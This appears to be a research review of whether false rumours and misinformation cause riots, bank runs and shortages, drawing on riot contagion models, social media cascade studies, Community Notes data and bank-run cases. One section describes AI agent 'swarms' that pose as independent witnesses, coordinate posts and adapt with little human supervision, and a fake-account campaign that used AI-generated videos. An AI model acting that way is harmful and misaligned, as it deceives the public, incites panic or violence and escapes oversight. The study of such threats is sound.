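Researchers who study unrest have mostly asked whether true news of one riot makes another more likely, which is a simpler question than whether a false rumour caused a riot. A bank's old accounts can show that it would probably have survived without a run, but no similar records can show that a town would have stayed quiet without a rumour. If true news of a riot does make another more likely, a false report could probably have the same effect on people who believed it.

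### Contagion or a shared cause

Riots often cluster in time and place, but this doesn't prove that one riot led to another, because a shared cause can produce the same pattern. Hot evenings bring people onto the streets in many cities at once. The murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968 angered people across the United States on the same night. Riots may break out in two neighbouring suburbs in the same week because the same police force mistreats people in both.

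Riots with a shared cause should break out in different towns at about the same time, whether or not the towns hear about each other, while riots set off by news of other riots should follow the spread of that news. Researchers can therefore compare towns that heard about a riot with similar towns that did not, or check whether unrest moves outward from where it began. Both methods can mislead because news and anger tend to reach the same places. Accidents that change who gets the news without changing how angry people are provide better evidence, but they are rare.

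### Television and the American riots of the 1960s

In 1970 the sociologist Seymour Spilerman looked for contagion among American riots and found none. He concluded that the only useful predictors were the size of a city's Black population and whether the city was in the South, where riots were less common. Myers (2000) returned to the question in *The Diffusion of Collective Violence*, using a method that could follow each city's risk from day to day. His data covered 313 cities that had a total of 752 riots between 1964 and 1971, and 200 cities that had none. Each riot involved at least 30 people and some violence or damage.

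Myers modelled a city's risk of a riot on a given day as

h = exp[αX + Σ(βV + γW + δZ)].

X stands for the city's own characteristics, such as its population. The sum runs over all earlier riots. V is how severe the earlier riot was, W is how readily this city responds to riots elsewhere, and Z is the link between this city and the one where the earlier riot happened, such as their distance or a shared television station. The Greek letters are weights that Myers estimated from the data. If riots did not affect each other, the weights in the sum would be close to zero.

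Myers treated two cities as linked by television if one was within 60 miles of a network station in the other. When a city with a station had a riot, the risk in the cities it broadcast to nearly quadrupled the next day. Some of that increase came from other things neighbouring cities share. Myers controlled for the season, distance, the severity of recent riots and how many there had been, and separated out the effect of any riot within range of the same station. A riot in the station's home city still doubled the next day's risk, and the effect faded within about a week.

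This is a large increase in a very small risk. Across all 513 cities, the chance of a riot on an average day was about one in 2,000. Even four times that risk is only about one in 500, so most cities where people saw a riot on the news did not have one the next day.

Severe riots were more contagious than mild ones, and cities with small Black populations responded to riots elsewhere more than cities with large ones did. Adding contagion to a model with only Spilerman's predictors and a city's past riots raised a standard measure of fit from 464 to 1,438, but required 13 extra terms. Myers had no record of what each station broadcast. Cities with television stations were also regional centres, connected to surrounding towns by newspapers, bus routes and residents' relatives, so his measure of television links may partly reflect those other connections. His count of recent riots would also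 account only crudely for a national shock like King's murder.

Andrews and Biggs found similar evidence in a study of peaceful protest, the 1960 sit-ins against segregation in the American South. *The dynamics of protest diffusion* reports that news media were crucial in carrying word of protests between cities, and that small groups of committed activists did much to organise them. It found little evidence that the sit-ins spread between cities through social networks.

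### A wave of riots in France

On 27 October 2005, two boys died in an electricity substation in Clichy-sous-Bois, near Paris, while trying to escape a police patrol. Rioting began there and reached more than 800 municipalities in three weeks. *Epidemiological modeling of the 2005 French riots* (Bonnasse-Gahot, Berestycki and colleagues, 2017) fitted a model of infectious disease to daily police reports. It counted each incident as one event, whether stone-throwing or five burnt cars, and used 6,877 records covering 44 days.

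Their model divides people into those who might join, those who are rioting and those who have stopped. Let λ be the expected number of riot events a day in one town, and σ the number of further events that people who have not yet joined could produce. Then

change in λ per day = βσλ − ωλ

change in σ per day = −βσλ.

The term βσλ represents recruitment, which rises with both the number of rioters and the number of people left to join, and ωλ represents rioters leaving because of arrest, fear or tiredness. A riot grows only if βσ/ω is above 1 at the start. The researchers estimated ω at 0.26 per day, so people rioted for about four days on average. If βσ/ω started at 2, for example, the riot would double in under three days and peak once half of the potential rioters had joined.

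To connect the towns, the researchers replaced λ in the recruitment term with the activity people could see or hear about from their own town:

Λₖ = Σⱼ Wₖⱼ λⱼ.

This adds up the events in every town j, each multiplied by a weight W that falls with distance from town k. In the version for the Paris region, doubling the distance cut an event's influence by about 37%. An event in a person's own municipality had an estimated influence equal to that of about 120 events ten kilometres away. The model covered the region's 1,280 municipalities with eight adjustable numbers and a single shock, in Clichy-sous-Bois. The researchers assumed that the number of potential rioters in each town was proportional to its number of men aged 16 to 24 who had left school without a diploma.

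The model reproduced the rise and fall of rioting in each area and, roughly, its timing. Across the 12 most active municipalities, the correlation between the predicted and actual dates of the peak was 0.80. A similar model of the whole country gave a correlation of 0.77. The Paris model also predicted rioting in Fleury-Mérogis, a town for which the researchers had no police data. They then found press reports that someone had burnt down a kindergarten there.

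The best evidence against a shared cause comes from a version of the national model in which distance had no effect. News of the boys' deaths reached all of France at once, so if national anger had been enough to cause the riots, they should have peaked everywhere at the same time. This version predicted that they would, and it fitted the data far worse than the original model. The real riots moved outward from Clichy-sous-Bois over several days. Local causes that moved the same way, such as police leaving one suburb to reinforce another, could explain some of this pattern, because the model did not include police.

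The model explains less about how riots start. Bonnasse-Gahot and colleagues concede that its condition for a riot seems too easy to meet, since almost any disturbance would start one at any time. They suggest that months of rising tension had made people unusually ready to join. In such a model, a false report could supply the initial shock, but the same report a year earlier might have had no effect. If people responded to false reports as they did to real events, a believable false report of cars burning in their own town would have far more effect than one of a riot across the region.

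### Looters who travel

The French rioters mostly stayed in their own neighbourhoods, but in London in August 2011 many people travelled to riot, often to shopping areas such as Croydon and Clapham Junction. *A mathematical model of the London riots and their policing*, by Davies, Fry and colleagues, adapts a type of model that planners use to predict where people will shop. It uses police records of the crimes and of where the suspects lived.

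In the London model, a simulated resident first decides whether to take part, which is more likely in deprived areas and when rioting is already succeeding. The resident then chooses a place, preferring somewhere close but willing to go further for a large shopping centre with few police. Police arrest some of those who come. The model reproduced the general pattern of the disorder, and the researchers concluded that the city's layout put some areas at greater risk. They also used the model to test how many police would be needed, and how quickly. But they built contagion into the model, so its success is weak evidence that contagion occurred. The French researchers ran a stricter test by comparing their model with a version that left out distance.

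If looters choose places where they think others are already looting, a false report could send them to a quiet street. People told an official panel on the 2011 riots that news coverage made rioting "a self-fulfilling prophecy" by attracting looters to areas they believed were already seeing serious trouble, according to *'Spread of rioting helped by TV images of police'*. A case would pass all four parts of the test if an exaggerated report drew the first looters to a peaceful high street and they would otherwise have stayed away. However, the panel was reporting what people felt, and a resident would find it hard to know why a looter had come.

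### When the network fails

Angry posts often come before protests. *Modelling the spillover from online engagement to offline protest* (2025) cites earlier research in which heated discussion on social media predicted activity in the Occupy movement and in Spain's Indignados protests. But people who plan to protest often talk about it first, so the posts may have had no effect. Economists have found two natural experiments that help separate the effect of social media from the effect of the anger behind it.

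Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied Russia's protests over the disputed election of December 2011. VK, the country's main social network, began among students who attended St Petersburg State University with its founder, Pavel Durov. They invited friends from home, so VK spread earlier in some cities than in others. The economists compared cities that sent many students to the university in Durov's years with cities that sent many a few years earlier or later. A 10% increase in VK users raised the number of protesters by 19% and the probability of a protest by 4.6%.

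The economists concluded that VK made protests easier to organise. It does not seem to have worked by turning people against the government, since its spread slightly increased support for the government. This suggests that a false report of unrest might do more by supplying a time and a place than by changing people's opinions.

In Germany, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz compared attacks on refugees with the number of posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland. In weeks with many such posts, attacks rose more in towns where Facebook was popular than in otherwise similar towns. An unmeasured difference between the towns could still explain this, so they also looked at internet and Facebook outages. The extra attacks in towns with many Facebook users largely disappeared during outages. Outages don't make people less hostile to refugees, so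 the drop is hard to explain if the posts and attacks merely shared a cause.

These two studies are the strongest evidence that social media can increase unrest, but they measure the effect of access to a social network rather than of particular posts, and they don't separate false reports from true ones.

### Do people catch unrest?

Many crowd psychologists object to comparing riots with disease. Reicher, Stott and Drury, in *London's 2011 riots*, attribute the disorder to deprivation and poor policing, and criticise politicians and commentators for blaming the rioters without looking for underlying causes. In their account, people join a riot because they identify with the rioters and share their grievance, often against the police. Flu can infect anyone exposed to it, but millions of Londoners watched the 2011 riots on television without joining in.

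The French data largely support them on who joins a riot. When Bonnasse-Gahot and colleagues used each town's total population instead of its number of young men without diplomas, the model fitted badly, and adjusting the other numbers could not fix it. Marseille had less rioting than its poverty would predict. The researchers, who model rioting as an epidemic, offer an explanation based on identity. They suggest that people in Marseille think of themselves as Marseillais before French, and so felt less concerned by events near Paris.

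But shared identity does not explain why the riots peaked on different days in different places, because people had the same identities and grievances the month before. Myers uses "contagion" to mean only that one riot changes the chance of another. He thinks people watch what happens to earlier rioters and then decide for themselves, and he rejects the old idea that crowds sweep people into a mindless frenzy. The psychologists could accept this definition of contagion. It implies that a false report of a riot would mainly affect people who already sympathise with the supposed rioters, however many others see it.

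### What the Kerner Commission found about rumours

The best-known figure on rumours and riots comes from the National Advisory Commission on Civil Disorders (1968), usually called the Kerner Commission, which President Lyndon Johnson set up to investigate the riots of 1967. The Commission wrote in the chapter *Control of Disorder* that rumours "significantly aggravated tension and disorder" in more than 65% of the disorders it studied. CityLab (2015) later wrote that rumours "helped incite" 65% of them, which is a stronger claim because a rumour can make a riot worse without having started it.

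The Commission named only Tampa and New Haven as places where a rumour had set off the violence. It cited Detroit and Newark, which had the most intense riots of that summer, as examples of cities where rumours had made work harder for police and community leaders even when they had not set off the violence. The Commission surveyed only 24 disorders in depth, so if the percentage refers to those, it means about 16. It did not compare them with cities that had rumours but no riot, so the figure doesn't show how often rumours lead to riots. Riots also produce rumours, as frightened people try to work out what is happening.

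*Rumor Control During Civil Disorders* (Webb, 1969) describes the Tampa case. Early in the unrest a deputy sheriff died, and news agencies reported that rioters had killed him. Reporters learned within half an hour that he had died of a heart attack, but by then, Webb writes, the city was in turmoil. The next day callers told police that 20 Black men had gathered, bare to the waist and carrying clubs, but the men were construction workers at work.

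Neither report was self-fulfilling, even if both made the riot worse. The first described a killing, but the death was from a heart attack, and rioting could not change that. Unrest had begun before the deputy died, so it is unclear how much of the later violence would have happened without the reports.

Other false reports did not come true. In April 1968, during the riots after King's murder, people in Chicago heard that the entire business district was in flames and that the activist Stokely Carmichael had landed by submarine from Lake Michigan. The city ran a telephone service, Rumor Central, to check such stories. When a caller described trouble that the staff hadn't heard about, they phoned random residents of that street and asked whether they could see any. Webb considered the service a success, but gave no comparison to show whether it prevented any violence.

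### The British riots of 2024

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Within hours, social media posts gave him the false name Ali Al-Shakati and described him as an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. The killer, Axel Rudakubana, was born in Cardiff. Police announced his place of birth that evening. On 30 July they said the name was wrong, and that night a crowd attacked police outside a Southport mosque. A judge let the media publish Rudakubana's name on 1 August, but the disorder kept spreading, and on 4 August rioters attacked hotels housing asylum seekers in Rotherham and Tamworth.

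Police made more than 1,500 arrests and needed about 40,000 extra officer shifts in ten days, according to Jacques's *Quick fixes not enough to address policing lessons of summer 2024 disorder* (2025). More than 300 officers were injured, according to Eastern Eye's *Watchdog slams police for handling of anti immigration riots*.

Official inquiries agree that false claims made matters worse but differ on how much. Ofcom, the communications regulator, found a clear and direct connection between the riots and activity on social media and messaging apps. *City riots fed by transnational and trans-topic web-of-influence* (2025) objects that Ofcom relied on small sets of specific cases, which could not show how the connection worked at scale. A parliamentary committee reported in April 2025 that contempt of court rules had limited what police could disclose and that disinformation had filled the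 gap. In July, another committee concluded that social media companies' business models had "endangered public safety" after the murders, according to Wiggin's *Social media, misinformation, and harmful algorithms*.

The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, was more cautious about causes. According to About Manchester's *Police ill equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious*, its May 2025 report found that the causes were complex and that the speed and volume of online content further fuelled the spread of disorder. Inspectors thought most of those inciting violence were disaffected individuals, influencers or groups, not extremists. They found no "conclusive or compelling evidence" that any specific group or network had planned and coordinated the riots. *City riots fed by transnational and trans-topic web-of-influence*, by contrast, interprets Ofcom's investigation as suggesting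 that far-right groups' strategic use of social media drove the near-simultaneous outbreaks.

The sharpest disagreement comes from the Children's Commissioner for England, whose office spoke to children police had arrested. The Free Speech Union, which campaigns against restrictions on speech, quotes her conclusion that these conversations "do not support the prevailing narrative" blaming online misinformation, racism or other right-wing influences. The children's accounts deserve weight, but they aren't conclusive, because a boy might join a riot after seeing a crowd without knowing that some of the first people in it came because of a false name. In Granovetter's threshold model, those first few people can determine whether everyone else riots.

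The claim about the attacker passes the first part of the four-part test because it was false when people first made it. It probably passes the second, since a crowd that believed the killer was Muslim had an obvious reason to target a mosque. It fails the third because a riot could not change who had committed the murder, so it was a false alarm with serious consequences rather than a self-fulfilling report.

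It is unclear whether the riots would have happened without the false name. The murders had caused great anger, and much of the violence came after the media had published the killer's real name. The false name may never have been essential, or the correction may have come too late, because by then people were responding to news of riots in other towns. None of the inquiries had a comparable town that had heard about the murders but not the false name.

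### The list for 7 August

As the riots continued, a list of about 39 addresses circulated on the messaging app Telegram, with calls to gather there at 8 p.m. on Wednesday 7 August. Most of the addresses belonged to immigration law firms and advice centres. Police prepared for more than 100 gatherings, law firms closed early and shopkeepers boarded up their windows. That evening, thousands of counter-protesters came out in Walthamstow in east London, and in Brighton, Bristol, Liverpool and other places. Most of the listed addresses drew few or no anti-immigration protesters.

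It is hard to say whether the list was false when it first circulated, because it was partly a threat and partly a call to action, and its author may have hoped that readers would make it true. Anyone who repeated it as a report that rioters were coming to all 39 places turned out to be wrong. People certainly acted on the list, so it passes the second part of the test. But the attacks did not follow, so it fails the third part, and the fourth does not apply.

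The list may even have prevented attacks, because would-be rioters could see that thousands of opponents and many police would be waiting for them. But courts had also begun jailing people for the earlier riots, which may have kept some away regardless of the list. The list was closer to Merton's suicidal prophecy if many people had planned to attack the addresses before hearing about the counter-protests. If hardly anyone had, it was a false alarm, and businesses lost a day's work because of it.

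The counter-protesters responded to news of their opponents' plans, unlike the people in Hager's German experiments. But a list of local addresses under threat is much more informative than an estimate of turnout, because people can see which neighbours to protect, and when and where.

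## Social media data: how far false reports travel and how fast they are corrected

When people share a list like the one for 7 August on a public network, researchers can measure how many people pass it on and how quickly. They usually study a sharing cascade, which is one original post and everyone who reshared it, directly or through someone else. Its size is the number of people involved. Its depth is the number of reshares in the longest chain, and its breadth is the largest number of people who are the same number of reshares away from the original post. Speed is the time it takes to reach a given size or depth.

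Suppose someone posts that a bank is failing and nine people share it. If all nine share the original post, the cascade has a depth of 1 and a breadth of 9. If each person instead shares it from the previous person in a chain, the depth is 9 and the breadth is 1. Researchers also calculate the number of steps between two people in the cascade, averaged over all pairs, which is 1.8 in the first case and about 3.7 in the second. If ten people each post the claim without having seen it elsewhere, they start ten cascades.

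### True and false news

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced about 126,000 cascades of stories shared by three million people on Twitter (now X) between 2006 and 2017. Six fact-checking organisations had investigated the stories. The largest 1% of false cascades usually reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

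False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, even after the researchers allowed for differences between the accounts that posted them. Automated accounts sped up true and false stories equally, so the difference came from people's choices. Vosoughi and his colleagues suggest that people prefer to share new information, since the false stories differed more from what users had recently seen.

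The difference was largest for political news and smaller for financial information, natural disasters and terrorism, which are closer to bank runs and shortages. The sample included only claims that fact-checkers had chosen to investigate, so it probably left out statements such as a bank's accurate report that it is open as usual.

Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed the Twitter data by comparing only cascades of the same size, and the differences in shape between true and false cascades disappeared. According to Stanford News (2021), a true story and a false one that had each reached 100 people could not be told apart by how they had spread. The false cascades had been deeper and broader because they were larger. Matching cascades by size does not test the finding that false stories tended to reach more people,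 so that finding still stands.

A bank therefore can't recognise a false rumour by the shape of its cascade. But Juul and Ugander conclude that making false stories less "infectious" may be enough to limit their spread. A small reduction can have a large effect. If each person who shares a rumour leads 0.9 others to share it on average, one post produces a cascade of about ten people. Lowering that average to 0.8 halves the cascade to about five.

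These cascade shapes are partly guesswork, because Twitter credits every retweet to the original poster and researchers have to infer how the post passed from one user to the next. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) warns that the potential for error grows with cascade size.

Facebook's own records avoid most of this problem. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) used these records to study about a billion posts that American adults reshared around the 2020 election. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner. Among posts with at least 100 reshares, those that fact-checkers had rated false spread more slowly than others and averaged 682 reshares, compared with 919 for all posts. They also travelled through longer chains of people, even when compared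 with posts reshared the same number of times.

The likely reason is that Facebook penalised Pages and Groups that repeatedly posted false claims, but the policy largely didn't apply to ordinary users. Users started 89% of the large false cascades, which had to spread from friend to friend instead of from a Page with millions of followers. Whether false reports spread more than true ones therefore seems to depend on the network and its rules.

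*A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023), which covered Chile's social unrest and the COVID-19 pandemic, found that false content on Twitter reached 3,000 users in two hours, while true content took six hours. It measured replies, which made up only a fifth of interactions.

### How common AI-made posts are

Much of the evidence on misleading AI-made posts comes from Community Notes, a system that lets volunteers correct posts on X. One volunteer writes a note and others rate it. X displays the note only if enough raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

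*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) examines 82,076 posts that received helpful notes between January 2023 and January 2025. The researchers used a language model to identify 6,024 of the posts (7.3%) as AI-made, based on the notes. They also used it to classify each post by topic and believability, and checked samples of its answers against human readers' answers.

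| | AI-made posts | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| About politics | 39% | 47% |
| About entertainment | 19% | 10% |
| Low believability | 77% | 62% |
| Average followers of the account | 596,000 | 882,000 |

The AI-made posts received 40% more views and 17% more reposts on average. After the researchers adjusted for topic, media type, account size and other differences, the gaps were 12% and 16%. However, many of the AI-made posts were entertaining pictures that few people would have mistaken for news.

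In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) studied a larger and newer collection of about 152,000 pairs of notes and posts with misleading images or videos, up to January 2026. They classified 16.3% of the image pairs and 12.8% of the video pairs as AI-made. The number of AI-made images and videos has been rising, often after companies released new generators. These shares are higher than Drolsbach's partly because her sample included posts with no pictures and ended a year earlier.

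Real pictures with false captions were still far more common, making up 60% of the image entries and 76% of the video entries. For example, someone who wants to fake a queue outside a bank can use an old photograph of a different bank.

AI-made images were 1.56 times as common among the most popular 1% of posts as among all posts in the collection, and AI-made videos were 1.25 times as common. But people tended to like them without replying or reposting. They are therefore less suited to starting a panic than their popularity suggests, because a like spreads a warning less than a repost does.

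Both studies miss convincing fakes that no volunteer recognised. A fake could end up in the comparison group if its note corrected the claim without mentioning AI. AI-made posts may therefore seem less believable in these data than they are.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, used automatic detectors instead of notes to find AI-made content in posts from July to September 2024 about the US presidential election. The detectors labelled about 12% of the images and 1.4% of the texts as AI-made, whether or not they were misleading. If the text detector mislabelled even 1% of human-written posts, most of that 1.4% would be errors.

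About 10% of the people who shared AI-made images shared 80% of them. The most influential spreaders were more likely than others to pay for X's Premium subscription, lean right politically and behave like automated accounts.

### Accounts that pose as witnesses

A group of accounts could exploit people's trust in independent witnesses. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a "swarm" of AI agents that keep consistent identities, work towards a shared goal while wording their posts differently, and adapt to people's responses with little human supervision. Readers might see what looks like hundreds of people agreeing and not realise that the posts have a single author.

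Schroeder and his co-authors say the harms may occur under certain conditions. They also note that a Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users saw 70% of its content. According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), the necessary technology is emerging, but there is no proof yet that anyone has widely deployed fully autonomous swarms, which it distinguishes from networks of invented people directed by human operators.

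*We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) describes a human-directed network of more than 50 fake accounts on X that called for both a bank run and an uprising. Many of the accounts posed as ordinary Iranians. The researchers think the Israeli government or a contractor working for it most likely ran the network. The accounts posted mainly during office hours and from a desktop version of X, which suggests a professional team.

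Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. Two days later, the accounts told Iranians to withdraw their money and posted videos of long queues at banks. At least two of the posts showed signs of being AI-generated, such as a person whose body blurred and lost its shape. Even if real queues had followed, it would have been hard to attribute them to the videos, because people in a country under attack have good reason to want cash.

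On 23 June, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds political prisoners. While the strikes were apparently still under way, one of the accounts posted an AI-made video of the bombing. The first genuine video of the aftermath that the researchers could find was posted about a minute later. Others among the accounts said they had heard the explosions. Several international news outlets republished the fake video as real.

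The accounts then told people in Tehran that the area was safe and urged them to go to the prison and free the inmates. Most of these posts got almost no response from real users. One got 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes, but the campaign failed to bring people to the prison. In the theory of information cascades, the first few reports have the most influence, and the fake witnesses were among the first to report. The danger may explain why the campaign failed, since going to a prison during an air raid is much more dangerous than withdrawing money from a bank.

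### How long corrections take

Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, studied 1.8 million Community Notes and found that only 11.5% received enough agreement from raters to be published. Published notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post, though some very slow notes probably inflate that average. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict.

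Chrysidis and colleagues found that the first volunteer note typically took 11.3 hours to appear on AI-made videos, compared with 9.1 hours on real videos with false captions. But once someone had written a note, raters were more likely to agree on it for AI-made videos (36%) than for miscaptioned ones (30%).

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, measured the effect of notes on 6,757 posts that received them in the spring of 2023. They compared each post with a weighted average of posts that had spread in a similar way but whose proposed notes never appeared.

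| | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |

The two columns differ because most of the activity came before the note. If a 13.5% cut in later views reduces total views by only 5.5%, later views would have made up about 41% of the total (5.5 / 13.5), and the other 59% had already happened. By the same calculation, about 75% of reposts came before the note.

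Half of the notes appeared within about 23 hours. Notes that appeared in the first 12 hours reduced a post's total reposts by about 25%, while those that took more than 47 hours reduced them by only 0.1%. Slaughter and his co-authors caution that fast and slow notes may have appeared on different sorts of posts, so speed may not explain the whole difference.

The small drop in views understates the note's benefit, because more than a third of all views came after the note appeared, when people could also see the correction. For a bank rumour, this could matter as much as a fall in sharing, since readers who see the note can tell that others have seen it too.

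X has since made the system faster and now automatically adds existing notes to other posts that use the same image, which should help against recycled photographs. But volunteers may be struggling to keep up. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), the number of notes submitted rose 59% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell 35%, so total ratings rose only about 3%.

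### Is a day fast enough?

Suppose that at nine in the morning someone posts a false video of a bank queue. At these typical speeds, someone would submit the first note at about eight that evening, and it would appear under the post at about eight the next morning. The petrol stations in the hypothetical town with half-empty tanks would have run dry the day before the note appeared.

A bank run can take longer, but perhaps not long enough for a correction to arrive in time. Depositors ran on Silicon Valley Bank the day after it announced its losses. If someone had posted a false report on the evening of the announcement, a typical note correcting it would have appeared late the next day, when most of that day's withdrawals had probably gone through.

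Banks and police can correct false reports themselves, without waiting for volunteers to do it. But the police correction in Southport did not prevent that night's attack outside the mosque. Even a quick correction can fail if people don't see it, don't believe it or are angry for other reasons.

We can't tell from any of these measurements how many people withdrew money, bought fuel or joined a march. A post can have a million views and reach very few of a bank's customers. If a bank has 50,000 customers in a country of 60 million adults, a million adults chosen at random would include only about 830 of them. A message in a group chat for the bank's business customers might reach many more customers, but it would not appear in any of these data.

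Sharing a rumour also doesn't reliably show who will act on it. One customer may repost it to mock it, while another may read it and move her savings without sharing it. To measure the effect on withdrawals, researchers would need to match a platform's records of who saw the rumour with a bank's records of who withdrew money and when. They would also need a comparison group of similar customers who had not seen the rumour.

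## Case reports of rumours that led to bank runs and shortages

In December 1973, police in Aichi, Japan, identified who had started, spread and acted on a false rumour about Toyokawa Shinkin, a local co-operative bank with sound finances. Arima, Saito and colleagues (2019) recount the case in *A Study of the Consistency Between Theoretical and Experimental Analysis of Bank Runs*.

On 8 December, two schoolgirls teased a friend who had just got a job at the bank, telling her that such banks were dangerous, meaning that robbers might hold them up. That evening she asked a relative whether this was true. The relative asked another relative, who lived near the bank and told a hairdresser that it seemed to be in danger. The owner of a dry-cleaning shop overheard the hairdresser repeating this. As the story spread from him and his wife, it became a definite statement that the bank would fail.

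On 13 December a man borrowed a dry cleaner's telephone and told his wife to withdraw ¥1.2 million. He needed the money for business and had not heard the rumour. The dry cleaner's wife took the call as proof of the rumour. She and her husband withdrew ¥1.8 million of their own and phoned about 20 acquaintances, one of whom spread the story by amateur radio. That day 59 people withdrew about ¥50 million. Many of the participants in Kiss and his co-authors' experiment misread harmless withdrawals as she had.

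Customers withdrew a total of about ¥2 billion, or roughly $7 million at the time. *Essential Countermeasures for Bank Runs* (Nagaoka and Takemura, 2009) reports that they took out ¥490 million in 1,650 transactions at one branch. The rumour was false and people acted on it, but the bank survived, so the case fails the third part of the four-part test. A rumour that customers were rushing to withdraw their money would have passed, because that did happen.

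Thirty years later, a woman in her twenties sent an email saying that another Japanese bank, the Bank of Saga, would fail on 26 December 2003. By the evening of the 25th about 200 people were queuing, and others joined when they saw the queue. Withdrawals were ¥18 billion to ¥19 billion higher than on the same day a year earlier, but this bank also survived.

### Swedbank's empty cash machines

On Sunday 11 December 2011, people in Latvia heard that Swedish-owned Swedbank, the country's largest bank, was in trouble. Some posts and text messages said that its cash machines in Sweden and Estonia had stopped working. Demand for cash rose to ten times its usual level, and by Monday morning 126 of the bank's 298 Latvian machines were empty, according to The Local's *Swedbank hit by 'Twitter-generated' Latvia panic* (2011).

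Another Latvian bank, Krajbanka, had failed three weeks earlier. The Baltic Times' *Rumors hit Swedbank* (2011) reports that many people in the queues said things had looked the same before that failure. Local governments also withdrew money. The council of the Jelgava region was told on the Saturday to move more than 1 million lats from Swedbank to the State Treasury, and the city of Jelgava withdrew its money too. Either transfer would have given residents who heard about it a better reason to worry than a tweet did.

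Swedbank was sound. Karlsson (2011) pointed out in *Don't believe the Swedbank collapse rumors* that it was very profitable and that its Baltic business could get cash from the Swedish parent, which could borrow from Sweden's central bank. Customers withdrew about 30 million lats ($57 million) in the first few days, only 1.5% of the bank's deposits. In *Merry Crisis and a Happy New Fear*, Oborune (2011) later put the total above 36 million lats.

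The claim that Swedbank was collapsing fails the third part of the test. But people in Latvia had also heard that they would be unable to withdraw money from cash machines, and for a while 42% of the machines were empty. This second claim comes close to passing all four parts, since the machines would have been very unlikely to run out on an ordinary Sunday.

Latvia's prime minister said someone had spread the rumours deliberately to destabilise the country. A month later, police were still looking for the source, according to The Local's *Swedbank in massive Latvia write down* (2012).

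### Bulgaria, China and London

Bulgaria's central bank announced on 17 June 2014 that all the country's banks had plenty of cash and enough capital. It named Corporate Commercial Bank among them, according to Gulf Times' *Accusations fly in Bulgaria's dramatic bank run*. Three days later, that bank ran out of cash. Nordea reports that customers had withdrawn 1 billion leva, and one person took out a fifth of it the day before the bank closed. Auditors later concluded that the bank needed to write off more than 4 billion leva of assets.

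The next target was First Investment Bank, a larger lender. People received alarming texts, emails and Facebook messages, including a "bulletin" on the risk of keeping money in Bulgarian banks. According to Bruegel's *A spam newsletter caused a bank run in Bulgaria*, the bulletin said that Corporate Commercial Bank was short of cash, which was true, and that the deposit guarantee fund was too small and the currency's peg to the euro might break.

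On Friday 27 June, customers withdrew about 800 million leva (€410 million) from First Investment Bank before it closed its branches early. Cash machines and online banking kept running, according to *Bulgarian central bank says banking system under attack*. Over the weekend the European Commission approved a credit line of 3.3 billion leva for the country's banks. First Investment Bank reopened on Monday to smaller queues of about 100 people, according to Novinite's *Bulgaria Jittery After Bank Run 'Plot'*.

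The bank did not fail, so this case also fails the third part of the test. Its soundness is harder to judge than Swedbank's. The European Central Bank found in 2019 that the bank needed about €263 million more capital, but a review five years later is weak evidence about its condition in 2014. Depositors still had good reason to be nervous. Customers of Corporate Commercial Bank could no longer withdraw their money, and insurance that pays out months later is little help to people who need the money for rent now.

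In March 2014, a rumour spread in Sheyang county in eastern China that a branch of Sheyang Rural Commercial Bank had refused to let a customer withdraw 200,000 yuan. NDTV's *How rumour sparked panic and three day bank run in Chinese city* (2014) reported that bankers and officials said this never happened, but Reuters could not verify the story either way. MarketPulse reported that three local credit co-operatives had failed in January. CNN Money's *China bank hit by multi-day cash run* (2014) noted that China had no deposit insurance until the following year.

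Hundreds of customers withdrew their savings over at least three days. By the second day the run had spread to another local bank, according to SHINE's *Banks in Chinese city display piles of cash to calm depositors*, but both banks kept paying out withdrawals.

Metro Bank in London faced a smaller scare in May 2019. WhatsApp messages said that it was about to collapse and urged customers to empty their safe-deposit boxes, and queues formed at several branches in west London. The bank denied the rumour and raised £375 million from investors within a week. It was solvent, but in January it had admitted understating the riskiness of some of its loans, and its shares had fallen sharply. Deposits fell by about £2 billion in the first half of 2019, but it is impossible to tell how much of that the messages caused.

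| Bank | What people heard | Response by customers | Did it come true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyokawa Shinkin, 1973 | The bank will fail | Withdrew about ¥2 billion | No |
| Swedbank in Latvia, 2011 | The bank is in trouble and its machines won't pay | Withdrew 30 to 36 million lats | Only for some machines, briefly |
| First Investment Bank, 2014 | Deposits are unsafe | Withdrew 800 million leva in a day | No, though branches closed early |
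| Sheyang Rural Commercial Bank, 2014 | The bank has run out of cash | Hundreds withdrew savings | No |
| Metro Bank, 2019 | The bank is about to collapse | Queued at several branches | No |

None of these banks failed because of a rumour, which is consistent with the historical American data. However, these cases probably share that data's bias towards banks that survived.

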